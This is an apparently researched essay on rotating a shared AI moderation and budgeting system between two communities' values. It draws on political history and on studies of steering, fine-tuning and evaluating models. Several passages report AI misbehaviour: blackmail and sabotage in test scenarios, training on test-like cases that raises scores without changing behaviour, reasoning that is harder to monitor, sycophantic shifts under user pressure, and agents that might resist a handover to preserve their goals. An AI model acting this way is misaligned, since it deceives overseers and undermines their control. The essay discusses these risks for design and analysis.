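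The instructions explained about 88% of the variation in economic answers and 93% in social ones, while differences between models explained less than 3% of either. The researchers acknowledge that the 88% and 93% figures are high partly because they chose outlooks that were far apart. But a model that resisted the instructions would still have stood out, and none did. The table shows how far each model moved on average from its uninstructed position, in points on 0-to-100 scales.

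| Model | Average movement |
|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3.6 Max Preview | 33.3 |
| GPT-5 | 31.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.2 |
| Grok 4.3 | 28.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 24.0 |

The gaps between adjacent results are too small to support a strict ranking, and a system that moves further toward a community's values doesn't necessarily match them more closely. Suppose that, without instructions, the town's system would leave up 80% of contested posts. The larger community wants it to leave up 10%, and gets 20%. The smaller community wants 100%, and gets 90%. The system has moved 60 percentage points for the larger community and 10 for the smaller one, but it misses both targets by 10 points.

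Bućan and colleagues found that the strongest right-wing economic instructions moved the models 52 points on average, while the strongest left-wing ones moved them only 38. The left-wing instructions still brought the models closer to the intended position, because six of the seven models had started on the left and had less far to go.

Even after allowing for their starting point, the models followed some instructions more closely than others. On the scale from authority to liberty, they began at about 56 on average. The strongest authoritarian instructions moved them to about 6, and the strongest libertarian ones to about 85. A community that wants posts removed might therefore get slightly more of what it asks for than one that wants them left up, although a political quiz is only a rough guide to how a model would moderate posts.

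Instructions also worked poorly for some mixtures of views. Few answers combined left-wing economics with traditional social views, or right-wing economics with progressive ones, even when the researchers asked for such a combination directly. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reports a similar weakness in smaller open models, clearest for a persona that was both authoritarian and left-wing. Those models nearly always answered, so the weakness was in the views they expressed. If the town's larger community wanted both protection for religion and generous public spending, the system might get one of the two wrong.

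Making a specification longer or more radical does not reliably move a model further. *Navigating the digital spectrum* found that richer descriptions helped larger models reach more extreme economic positions but did not help models with fewer than eight billion parameters. In the test by Bućan and colleagues, five of the seven models moved less on the economic scale under the most radical left-wing instructions than under the middle version.

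Moderate instructions, which most real communities would probably write, change answers less consistently across models than extreme ones do. Across the seven models, the changes in answers to individual questions had average correlations of 0.66 to 0.81 under extreme instructions, but only 0.34 to 0.46 under moderate ones. An operator who moved to another model could therefore get noticeably different decisions from the same moderate instructions.

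The language of a prompt also affects how well it steers a model. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) compared prompts favouring government power with prompts favouring individual rights in English, Romanian and Chinese. Gemma 3 27B responded strongly to them in all three languages, while Claude Sonnet 4 was resistant to them in some. Two communities that wrote their specifications in different languages might therefore not get systems that follow them equally well. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) tested prompts for 32 values and sorted models into three groups, from weakly to strongly steerable, so the choice of model mattered more there than in the test by Bućan and colleagues.

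Multiple-choice tests may exaggerate all of this, because a model that has to pick one label can't hedge. They also do little to test what happens when people argue back. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o shifted towards the user's stated view on contested questions and gave poor reasons for shifting. If residents could appeal against a removal by chatting with the system, members of the community whose turn it wasn't might persuade it to depart from the current specification. A moderation model that is given only a policy and a post doesn't have this problem.

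Such a model also starts afresh at each handover. A more elaborate system might look up past decisions to stay consistent, and would then find ones made during the other community's turn. The operator should label each stored decision with the specification it was made under, and keep the system from following the other side's decisions as precedent.

### Training a model for each community

Bućan and colleagues regard gaps in the range of values a model can adopt as more serious than a biased starting point, because an operator can correct the starting point with instructions but must change the model itself to close a gap. Fine-tuning changes the model, but it is less clear whether the new values would carry over to disputes missing from the training examples.

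*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a different kind of behaviour. Earlier Claude models sometimes blackmailed people or sabotaged work in fictional scenarios to achieve their goals. The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting very similar temptations, but misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the assistant's ethical reasoning, it fell to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples reduced it to about 1%.

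The team then achieved the same result with a twenty-eighth as much text, using examples in which a user faced the dilemma and the assistant gave advice. The model trained on these examples also did better in a broader audit. Training on cases resembling the test had improved test scores without reducing misbehaviour in separate audits.

Anthropic's interpretability team concluded in December that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

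This is discouraging for fine-tuning on posts marked "keep" or "remove", because those are bare demonstrations, the kind of example that worked worst for Kutasov and colleagues. The town would probably do better to ask members why they would keep or remove each post, and train on their reasons as well. But the research concerned serious misconduct by one company's models, and a community's moderation preferences may be easier or harder to teach.

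Poor generalisation would also make the two communities' models too alike. Kutasov and colleagues think that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model tends to fall back on what it learned in its original training. Two models built on the same base would fall back on the same training. In a new kind of dispute, a handover might therefore change very little, and the community whose values are further from the base model's would lose more.

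Trained values can also persist through later training. In the same research, the benefits of training on documents about Claude's constitution lasted through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its behaviour. This persistence helps safety teams, but it could be a problem for an operator who planned to save money by retraining a single model at every handover. The later training in these experiments reinforced the earlier values rather than opposing them, so the results don't show how much of those values would survive a reversal. Keeping two separately trained models would avoid this problem.

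A cleaner switch may eventually be possible. Anthropic has described a method for confining potentially harmful knowledge to specific modules of a model, which developers can switch on or off. But the method controls what a model knows, and a community's values may be much harder to confine.

### Shared components and personal weights

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* proposes a cheaper way to change values, using the jury of reward models described earlier. Training a full reward model for every person would be expensive, so the method gives everyone the same small set of components and fits only their weights. It works as follows:

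1. A large group of people compare pairs of answers. From their choices, the developer learns a few shared reward components, each of which scores an answer on one dimension where people differ.
2. Each person, or annotator, gets one weight per component. Multiplying the weights by the components' scores and adding up the results gives that person's score for any answer.
3. When a decision comes up, a jury of these personal reward models votes on the main model's candidates.
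4. When values change, new participants answer a small selection of the original questions. The developer fits weights for them, leaves the components alone and adds the newcomers to the pool of jurors.

In the paper's demonstration, Freedman uses six components from moral psychology: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. One question is whether the law should punish blasphemy, which is close to the town's dispute. The next table compares an answer for punishment with one against it, using the average weights of two types of simulated person. The table leaves out loyalty because both answers score 0 on it.

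| | Care | Equality | Proportionality | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of "punish" | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Rating of "don't punish" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Weights of a 16th-century traditionalist | 0.5 | −1.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Weights of a 21st-century progressive | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 | −0.4 | −0.6 |

The traditionalist's score is −0.5 + 0.8 + 1.2 + 2.4 = 3.9 for "punish" and −1.7 for "don't punish". The progressive's scores are −2.6 for "punish" and 3.0 for "don't punish". The answers have the same ratings for both people, and only the weights differ.

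For a rotation, the operator would fit weights for members of both communities and seat only one community's jurors during each turn. The operator would not have to retrain the main model, and earlier work cited in the paper found that ten comparisons can be enough to fit a new person. In the demonstration, the fitted weights ranked pairs of answers the same way as the simulated person's true weights 86% to 91% of the time, depending on the century. The method would probably fit real people less well, because Freedman built the simulated people from the same six components that the method used to describe them.

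The demonstration also happens to support taking turns. Freedman set up juries of 30, some from a single century and some drawn equally from the 16th, 20th and 21st, and had them vote on gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. On the mixed juries, the answer that 21st-century jurors preferred was never the most frequent winner on any question, under any of four voting rules. Rotating among single-century juries would have given those jurors a third of the decisions, matching their share of the seats.

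The voting rule also mattered on mixed juries. For gender equality and marriage, two of the rules usually chose the 16th-century favourite and the other two the 20th-century one. Single-century juries picked the same winner under all four rules in seven of nine cases. This suggests that a town that rotated its juries instead of mixing them would have less reason to fight over the voting rule, though three questions are too few to be confident.

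The jury can only choose among the options the main model drafts, so if the model never drafts a budget that puts buses first, the smaller community's jurors can't choose one. The method should work better for forum posts, where both "keep" and "remove" are always available. The fixed components also limit the method. If none of them captures people's attachment to old buildings, no set of weights can express it, and the developer would have to learn new components from a new survey.

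To follow gradual changes in opinion, Freedman suggests a sliding window that keeps only the jurors recruited in the most recent rounds. A longer window provides more jurors but includes older views. If a population's values shift by at most δ per round, a window of ω rounds adds at most (ω − 1)δ/2 to the error, or 2δ for five rounds. The town would need a separate pool for each community, because in a shared window jurors from the last turn would keep voting in the next.

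*Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) tested prompts telling ordinary reward models which of 180 demographic groups to represent, and found almost no statistically significant effect. Most of the models matched the groups' opinions better without the prompt.

### Checking a handover from outside

Whichever method the town used, an outsider could check a handover by giving the system the same test before and after it. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) describes a suitable format, in which each scenario comes with several possible responses, each labeled with the values it reflects. In the town, members of each community would label a set of posts "keep" or "remove" without seeing the system's decisions.

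The set should include posts the communities disagree about, where the decisions should change, and posts they agree about, such as spam, where the decisions should stay the same. The outsider would run the test twice before the handover, to see how much the answers vary by chance, and once afterwards. The outsider would then score the system on how often it agrees with the labels of the community whose turn it is. For the budget, where there are few real decisions, the outsider could have the system rank last year's requests under each specification.

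Large failures are easy to detect. If the system matched the larger community's labels on 90 of 100 contested posts during its turn, but matched the smaller community's labels on only 70 of 100 during the next turn, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. Reliably detecting a drop from 90% to 85% would take roughly 700 posts. Once the outside evaluator had measured a shortfall, the operator could compensate by giving the affected community extra credit in the schedule.

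A good score would be much less informative if the operator had seen the questions. Kutasov and colleagues show that training on cases like the test can improve the score without changing behaviour elsewhere. They ran their own experiments on models originally trained before the test scenarios were published. The town's outsider should write new questions for each handover, keep them private, and reuse a few old ones so that the results are comparable.

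A test on the first day also can't show how the system will behave in the third week. Bućan and colleagues call their results a dated snapshot, because companies keep changing the models behind a given name. The outsider would need to repeat the test on unannounced dates, and include some long conversations if residents can argue with the system.

Some changes may affect behavior that the questions don't cover. Bućan and colleagues cite research by Chang and colleagues, who found that steering a model on one trait often changes others unintentionally. Instructions to tolerate religious insults might also make the town's system more tolerant of threats. Posts on which both communities agree would reveal this only if the outsider had included threats among them.

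A test of decisions also can't show why the system made them. It might leave up an insult because the smaller community's specification protects free speech, or because the post resembled a training example. Testers could tell which only from a case where the two reasons would lead to different decisions. The system's written reasoning may help less than it used to. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. His team is working on methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly, but using them requires access to the model's internals, and a town that rents its model from a company is unlikely to have that access.

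## What carries over to an AI system that several groups share?

Even if tests showed that the town's system changed its behaviour at every handover, the rotation could still fail as political rotations did. Those failures came mostly from people who wanted to keep control, and the town would have such people too.

| How political rotations failed | Example | Could it happen in the town? |
|---|---|---|
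| The holder refused to hand over | Sudan's army in 2021 | Yes, if one side or the developer controls the switch |
| The holder used an exit clause | Israel in 2020 | Yes, through an outage, a contract dispute or an "emergency" pause |
| The holder rewrote the rule | The Comoros in 2018 | Yes, and software offers almost no protection |
| One side made changes that the other couldn't undo | Malaysia's redrawn constituencies | Yes, and stored data adds new ways to do it |
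| A veto caused deadlock | Cyprus before 1963 | Yes, but the system would keep running on its old settings |
| The deal shut out unlisted groups | Colombia's National Front | Yes, for anyone who belongs to neither community |

### Who controls the switch

In the town, the power that soldiers gave Sudan's officers belongs to whoever can edit the policy file on the server.

One person with that access can do a lot. On 14 May 2025, somebody changed the prompt of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, to make it give a specific response on a political topic. Its developer, xAI, called the change unauthorised and promised to publish Grok's prompts from then on, according to VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* adds that whoever made the change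 got around the company's review process, and that xAI had blamed an unauthorised change for another incident that February.

Publishing the policy files would help the town only if residents could tell that the system was using the published text. An outsider could check this by comparing digital fingerprints, short codes that a program computes from a file and that change if anyone alters a word.

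The developer's power is harder to check because the developer can update or withdraw the model underneath both specifications. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the developer, the deploying organisation, the operator and the user may all have a claim on an AI agent's behaviour, and that who takes precedence is partly a governance choice. The town could run an open-weight model on its own servers, which would remove most of the developer's power but give more to the town's technicians.

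The system might also resist a handover. The same paper warns that sufficiently capable agents may have reasons to preserve their current goals. A moderation model that only answers "keep" or "remove" couldn't interfere with a handover, but an agent with access to the town's servers might be able to, so the system should have no way to edit the schedule or the policy files.

### Exit clauses and rewritten rules

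The town's contract could accidentally contain an exit clause, like the budget deadline that let Netanyahu stay in office. For example, many operators would restore the last working configuration after an outage, which would favour whichever community was in charge when the system went down.

A safer arrangement would use jointly agreed rules while the system is down or under dispute, then restart it on the specification that the calendar prescribes. The community that lost days to the interruption should also get them back. Otherwise, a community that preferred the joint rules to the other side's turn would gain from every outage during that turn.

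Rewriting the rule is a bigger danger. A community with 60% of the residents will probably elect most of the council, which could then vote to lengthen that community's turns or end the rotation. Automatic handovers wouldn't prevent this, because the scheduled job would simply carry out the new schedule. Azali had to overcome a constitution and a court in the Comoros, but the town's rotation might rest on a single council resolution. The rotation needs backing from a body that the larger community doesn't control, such as the regional government.

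### What outlasts a turn

A demolished building is the clearest case of entrenchment, but an AI system's data can also entrench one side's choices. LaCroix gives the example of predictive policing. Models that forecast crime usually learn from past arrests, which measure police activity better than they measure crime. Police make more arrests in districts that have too many officers, and the next model assigns even more officers there.

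The town would have a milder version of this problem if it regularly retrained its base model on recent forum decisions. The larger community makes those decisions in three months out of five, so the model would drift towards that community's values, and the smaller community would start each turn further from the behaviour it wanted. The operator should therefore train each community's model only on examples which that community has labelled.

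Turns can change people too. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes recent work on how people and AI systems shape each other over time, and Klassen and colleagues warn that a system could have an incentive to make preferences less diverse, because less diverse preferences might be easier to satisfy. A few strict months might drive the most outspoken members of the smaller community off the forum. If the town allocated turns by the number of active forum members, the larger community would gain turns by driving people away, so shares should depend on the number of residents instead.

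A group can also do harm by using its turn to undo everything the last group did. After the US government changed hands in 2025, officials from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) pasted descriptions of humanities grants into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" (diversity, equity and inclusion). *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) reports that they used the answers to cancel more than 1,400 grants. ChatGPT flagged a whaling museum for wanting to create an "inclusive" experience for visitors.

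A federal judge ruled the cancellations of humanities grants unconstitutional in May 2026. *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional* (Collins, 2026) reports that the government blamed ChatGPT for any classification by viewpoint, but the judge held the government responsible. She accepted that a new administration may pursue its own lawful funding priorities. But the governing law didn't allow officials to revoke awards wholesale under new ideological criteria, according to a passage of the ruling quoted in Techdirt's *Court To DOGE Bros*. It allowed them to end a grant if the recipient had substantially failed to meet the grant's purposes.

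In Massachusetts, another federal judge said a policy change could not alter the terms of existing grants (Law360, *Judge Says OMB Can't Change Grant Terms After Award*). The law is not settled, because the government has asked to pause a similar ruling while it appeals (Law360, *Feds Want Grant Ruling Foiling Priorities Stayed For Appeal*).

These grants are probably the closest real example of officials using an AI system to apply a new government's values to an old government's decisions, although they were not part of a rotation. The town could adopt the same distinction, so that a new turn can change what the system funds next but not cancel what it has already funded.

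### Vetoes and people with no turn

If the town's communities deadlocked over a new model or a change to the joint rules, the system would keep using the current model and rules. That would do less damage than the Cypriot veto over taxes, but it would give whichever side liked the existing rules a reason to block every change.

Software also makes vetoes easy. Belgian politicians have to collect signatures to use the alarm bell, but a community's AI agent could write an objection to every funding request within seconds. Since effort will no longer limit the number of objections, the town should set a limit.

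Rules that shut people out can last for decades. Sarajevo Times' *ECRI* (2026) reports that the Council of Europe's anti-racism commission found discrimination still in place in Bosnia's electoral system. The town could avoid naming communities by letting residents register support for a value specification and giving turns to any specification with enough support. This is easier with software than with a presidency, because adding a third or fourth policy file takes little work. But the register would list residents' political opinions, so the town would have to keep it secret.

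### What is easier with software

A scheduled job can switch policy files without the kind of vote that let Serbia's bloc block the handover of Yugoslavia's presidency. Turns can also be much shorter than a president's, because no new staff need training. But residents have to learn the new rules, so a turn on a forum should probably last at least about a month.

The operator can also run both specifications on every post and log both answers, while the system acts on only one. A presidency leaves no such record of what the other candidate would have decided. The log would show how much each turn mattered, measured by the number of posts on which the specifications disagreed. For example, suppose they disagreed on 60, 50 and 70 posts in the larger community's three months, and on 15 and 25 in the smaller community's two. The smaller community would have held 40% of the months but decided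 only 40 of the 220 disputed posts, or 18%. The town could then give the smaller community an extra month.

Such adjustments should be rare, because a community could manufacture disputed posts to change the count.

During the last week of each turn, the incoming community could also use the double log to see how its specification would have handled that week's posts and correct any mistakes before its own turn began.

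### Waiting for a friendly turn

People already time their requests when control of a public body is about to change. In 2024, Dartmouth College's basketball players were trying to form a union, and a regional official of the National Labor Relations Board had ruled that they were employees. The union withdrew the case three weeks before Donald Trump took office so that a board Republicans would soon control could not decide it. Golen (2024), in *Dartmouth basketball players are ending their attempt to unionize*, reports that the union wanted to preserve the precedent the players had set. Withdrawing the case protected what the union had gained while the board was friendlier.

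In the town, timing would matter much more for the forum than for the budget. Each budget round has a fixed amount of money, so requests saved for a friendly round mostly compete with each other. The forum has no such limit. Suppose half of all contested posts can wait, and the system judges each post once, under the rules in force when it appears. Everyone who can wait will post during the smaller community's months. The system will then leave up all of those posts and 40% of the rest, or 70% of the total, even though the smaller community holds only 40% of the months.

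The town could reduce this advantage by hiding posts instead of deleting them. The system would record both communities' verdicts when a post arrived, and at each handover it would show or hide old posts according to the incoming specification. A religious insult would then be visible for two months out of every five, regardless of when its author posted it. This departs from Marmor's advice to let a predecessor's decisions stand, but here that advice would reward people for timing their posts.

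Some advantage would remain, because most people who read a post do so in the first few days. An insult posted at the start of the smaller community's month would still reach most of its potential readers.

Hiding posts would also make the system treat two identical posts alike on any given day, regardless of when their authors wrote them. The system would still treat them differently from one month to the next, so hiding posts only partly answers Dworkin's objection. When it penalizes authors, however, the town should apply the specification in force when they wrote, because it would be unfair to ban someone in July for a post that the rules allowed in June.

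### What shared systems do now

*New UN guide keeps people in charge of AI in smart cities* (Gibson, 2026) reports that AI already answers residents' questions and selects roads for repair in many cities. In divided societies, the known deployments mostly collect people's views. United Nations staff used an AI-supported online dialogue to consult hundreds of Yemeni civil society representatives in 2020. According to Apolitical's *Voice matters*, a cross-community project in Northern Ireland that makes recommendations to a council replaced its flip charts and note-takers with an AI tool called Dembrane. Neither tool appears to make decisions or take turns between groups' values.

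Research on systems that answer to several people at once suggests some caution. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, tested 26 models on tasks such as following instructions from a chief executive and an engineer who wanted different things. Conflict between users made nearly all the models less accurate. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out instructions correctly 94.2% of the time when they were compatible and 86.8% when they clashed. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate fell from 86% to 62%.

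A rotation avoids some of this difficulty if the model receives only one specification at a time. The operator shouldn't put both specifications in one prompt and tell the model whose turn it is, because the model would then have to keep them apart. But the benchmark gave every user a fixed level of authority, so it didn't test authority that passes from one user to another.

The models also leaked information in long conversations. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. If both communities used the town's system to draft their specifications, it might reveal one side's plans to the other, so each should use a separate one. Yang and colleagues recommend that authority over a shared assistant come from an explicit policy that people can audit, and that users be able to contest its decisions.

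### A rotation for the town

These problems suggest the following design. The exact numbers matter less than the rules, and the town could change them before it started.

1. The communities agree on joint rules for matters that never rotate. These cover spam, threats, private data and fraud. They also cover posts about local elections, the council and the rotation itself, because a community that controlled the forum could otherwise silence criticism of its own turn.
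2. Forum turns last a month and budget rounds take place every six months. Both follow the order larger, smaller, larger, smaller, larger, and the town draws lots for where in that order each one starts.
3. Each budget round has $500,000. The smaller community controls 20% of the money in the larger one's rounds, and the larger controls 30% in the smaller one's.
4. A decision that nobody can undo needs more than a turn. Either community can object to it and delay it, up to twice in each cycle of five budget rounds.
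5. An independent keeper publishes the schedule, holds the logs and tests each handover.
6. The rotation renews by default. Any change to it needs a majority in each community and takes effect only after another full cycle.

The reserved shares in the third rule make the other side's rounds easier to bear, which did more than shorter turns to stabilise the rotation in the refusal game. They also keep the overall division in proportion. Over five rounds, the smaller community controls 20% of the money in three rounds and 70% in the other two, which comes to 40% of the total.

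The delay works in four steps:

1. The objecting community explains what would be impossible to reverse.
2. A panel that the keeper convenes decides within 14 days whether that is true. This is an easier question than whether a decision harms a community's identity.
3. If the panel agrees, the decision waits for six months while the two sides look for a version that somebody could reverse.
4. If they can't find one, the decision needs a majority in each community. If they still disagree, a single draw with odds of 60 to 40 settles the matter for 20 years, and the losing side gets an extra budget round.

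The 20-year limit matters because repeated draws would favour destruction. If the smaller community wanted to demolish something and could force a new draw every cycle, the thing would have a 60% chance of surviving the first draw but only about an 8% chance of surviving five.

The keeper could be the regional auditor or an official from another town, appointed with both communities' approval. *MPAC* (2026), a proposed protocol for AI agents that work for different people, starts from a similar problem. When nobody has authority over both sides' agents, the sides have to settle disagreements by mutual agreement, through an arbitration policy they accepted beforehand, or through an arbiter they both recognise. The town would use the published rules for nearly everything and the keeper's panel for the few questions that needed judgment.

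The server should accept a specification only if both the keeper and the community whose turn is starting have signed it digitally, because a keeper who could install any file alone would be a new danger. The outgoing community's signature isn't needed, so that community can't block the handover by withholding it. Each specification should be signed a week before the turn starts. If a community misses the deadline, its previous specification takes effect.

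The town would also need a contract requiring its supplier to keep the same version of the model for a full cycle, except for urgent security repairs. Before any replacement, the keeper would test both specifications on the new model.

Freedman's *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* warns about systems that hold on to old values, and gives the hypothetical example of a powerful AI built in 1956 and aligned to the morals of its researchers' time. A community that had not revised its specification for ten years would have a small version of this problem. Each community should therefore vote on its specification once per cycle.

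Either community could leave after giving one full cycle's notice, so that neither could leave just to avoid the next handover. What happens after an exit matters more than the notice period, because the larger community would have a strong reason to leave if doing so brought back majority choice. The default should instead be two forums and a budget that the council divides 60 to 40. The regional government could enforce this by making part of the town's funding depend on it. Without outside backing of this kind, a council majority could ignore the whole design.

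### Three decisions

Suppose a resident posts a cartoon that mocks a saint during one of the larger community's months. The system first checks the cartoon against the joint rules, which it passes because it contains no threat. Under the larger community's specification it should be removed, and under the smaller one's it should stay, so the system hides it and logs both answers. The resident receives a notice that names the specification and gives the date of the next handover, when the cartoon will appear. She can appeal to a human moderator, but only by arguing that the system misapplied the specification, not that the other community's rules are better.

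A cartoon about the mayor's position on blasphemy would fall under the joint rules because it could affect an election and might no longer be relevant after a month. People would argue about which posts fall under those rules, and the panel would have to settle some of those arguments.

Suppose the smaller community uses its round to give a night bus $100,000 for one year. The larger community, which would rather repair a church roof, controls the next round, but it can't cancel the grant while the bus operator is doing what the town paid for. After a year, the operator has to apply again. If the renewal falls in one of the larger community's rounds, the smaller one can pay for it from its reserved 20%, which is exactly $100,000. The bus would keep running, but the smaller community could fund nothing else in that round.

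A community might try to entrench its choices by promising ten years of funding. The town could prevent this by charging the full cost of each grant to the round in which it is awarded. A two-year grant for the bus would then use $200,000 of the smaller community's $350,000.

People would remain responsible for these decisions. In November 2026, two United Nations agencies published guidance on AI in cities. MoveTheNeedle.news' *UN smart city AI toolbox puts people in charge of public decisions* (2026) illustrates the guidance with software that recommends which roads to repair first. Dividing a limited budget means choosing among public priorities, so officials must be able to assess the recommendation and explain their choice. In the town, a named official would sign each list of grants and state which specification produced it. That official could correct errors but not replace the priorities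 of the community whose turn it was.

The monument is the hardest case. Suppose the smaller community asks for money to demolish a statue of a general whom the larger community honours. The system ranks the request first because the smaller community's specification gives it priority. The larger community objects, and the panel agrees that the demolition would be irreversible. During the six-month delay, somebody proposes moving the statue to a museum for $60,000.

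Moving the statue is reversible, so the smaller community could fund it as an ordinary decision in its own round. The larger community could then pay to bring the statue back, and the two might waste money moving it every year. To prevent this, the town could require each move to stand for a full cycle. If the smaller community insisted on demolition, the question would go to a vote in each community and then probably to the draw. Some residents would never accept a draw over something they considered sacred or shameful.

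The system might also miss that a request is irreversible, especially if whoever wrote it called a demolition "site improvement". The keeper should therefore publish all requests before each round, so either community can object in time.

### When separate systems or joint rules are better

A rotation needs someone to run it, a schedule, a panel and a good deal of trust. If each community had its own system, neither would have to hand over control, and neither could gain by waiting for a month when the policy favored it. The usual argument for sharing is that two institutions are expensive, but this is much weaker for software than for governments because a second policy file costs very little.

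Some researchers also doubt that a single system can serve opposed groups fairly. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) cites a separate argument by Henselmans and colleagues that one system cannot be fairly aligned with several stakeholders, and notes that stakeholders may set their own targets instead. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) favours a decentralised ecosystem with many sources of authority over AI. Rotation partly addresses this concern because the system has only one target at a time, but the town still has to divide the turns fairly.

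The forum could separate the communities with a simple personal filter. Every post that passed the joint rules would stay up, and each resident would choose which specification decided what she saw. Whether this beats a rotation depends on why insults bother the larger community. Suppose an insult that stays up does 1 unit of harm to that community, and 70% of this harm comes from seeing it. With filters, the larger community loses 0.3 per insult, compared with 0.4 under a 60–40 rotation. The smaller community loses almost nothing with filters, compared with 0.6 under the rotation. Both communities do better with filters whenever seeing the insults accounts for more than 60% of the harm.

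If the larger community objects mainly to the town allowing such posts at all, using filters is effectively the same as adopting the smaller community's policy. The town should probably ask residents whether that is their main objection before building a rotation for the forum.

Separation also has social drawbacks. Sarajevo Times reports that ethnic divisions persist in Bosnia's schools despite some progress, and most children in Northern Ireland still attend schools divided by religious background. Residents of a town with two forums might find it harder to discuss anything together, and those who belonged to both communities would have to choose one forum or follow both.

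If each community sent its own AI agent to negotiate over shared projects such as the bridge, the agents would still need a rule for breaking a deadlock, and taking turns could be that rule. Each agent would also have to stay loyal to its community while talking to the other side, a problem that *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) says researchers have not studied enough.

Joint rules are better when most people on both sides would accept a compromise. They treat identical cases the same way every month, give nobody a reason to wait for a more favorable month, and are easier for a model to follow than instructions from users who disagree. They also suit disputes over basic rights, where people may find it intolerable for a protection to lapse at the end of the month. But if the larger community can outvote the smaller one on every clause, the majority alone decides the rules, so each community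 would have to approve them separately.

In the town, filters might settle much of the forum dispute, and dividing the money would settle most disputes over small grants. The groups would then take turns mainly on the forum's front page, which everyone sees, and on projects that are too large to divide but that the town could later reverse or balance with another project.
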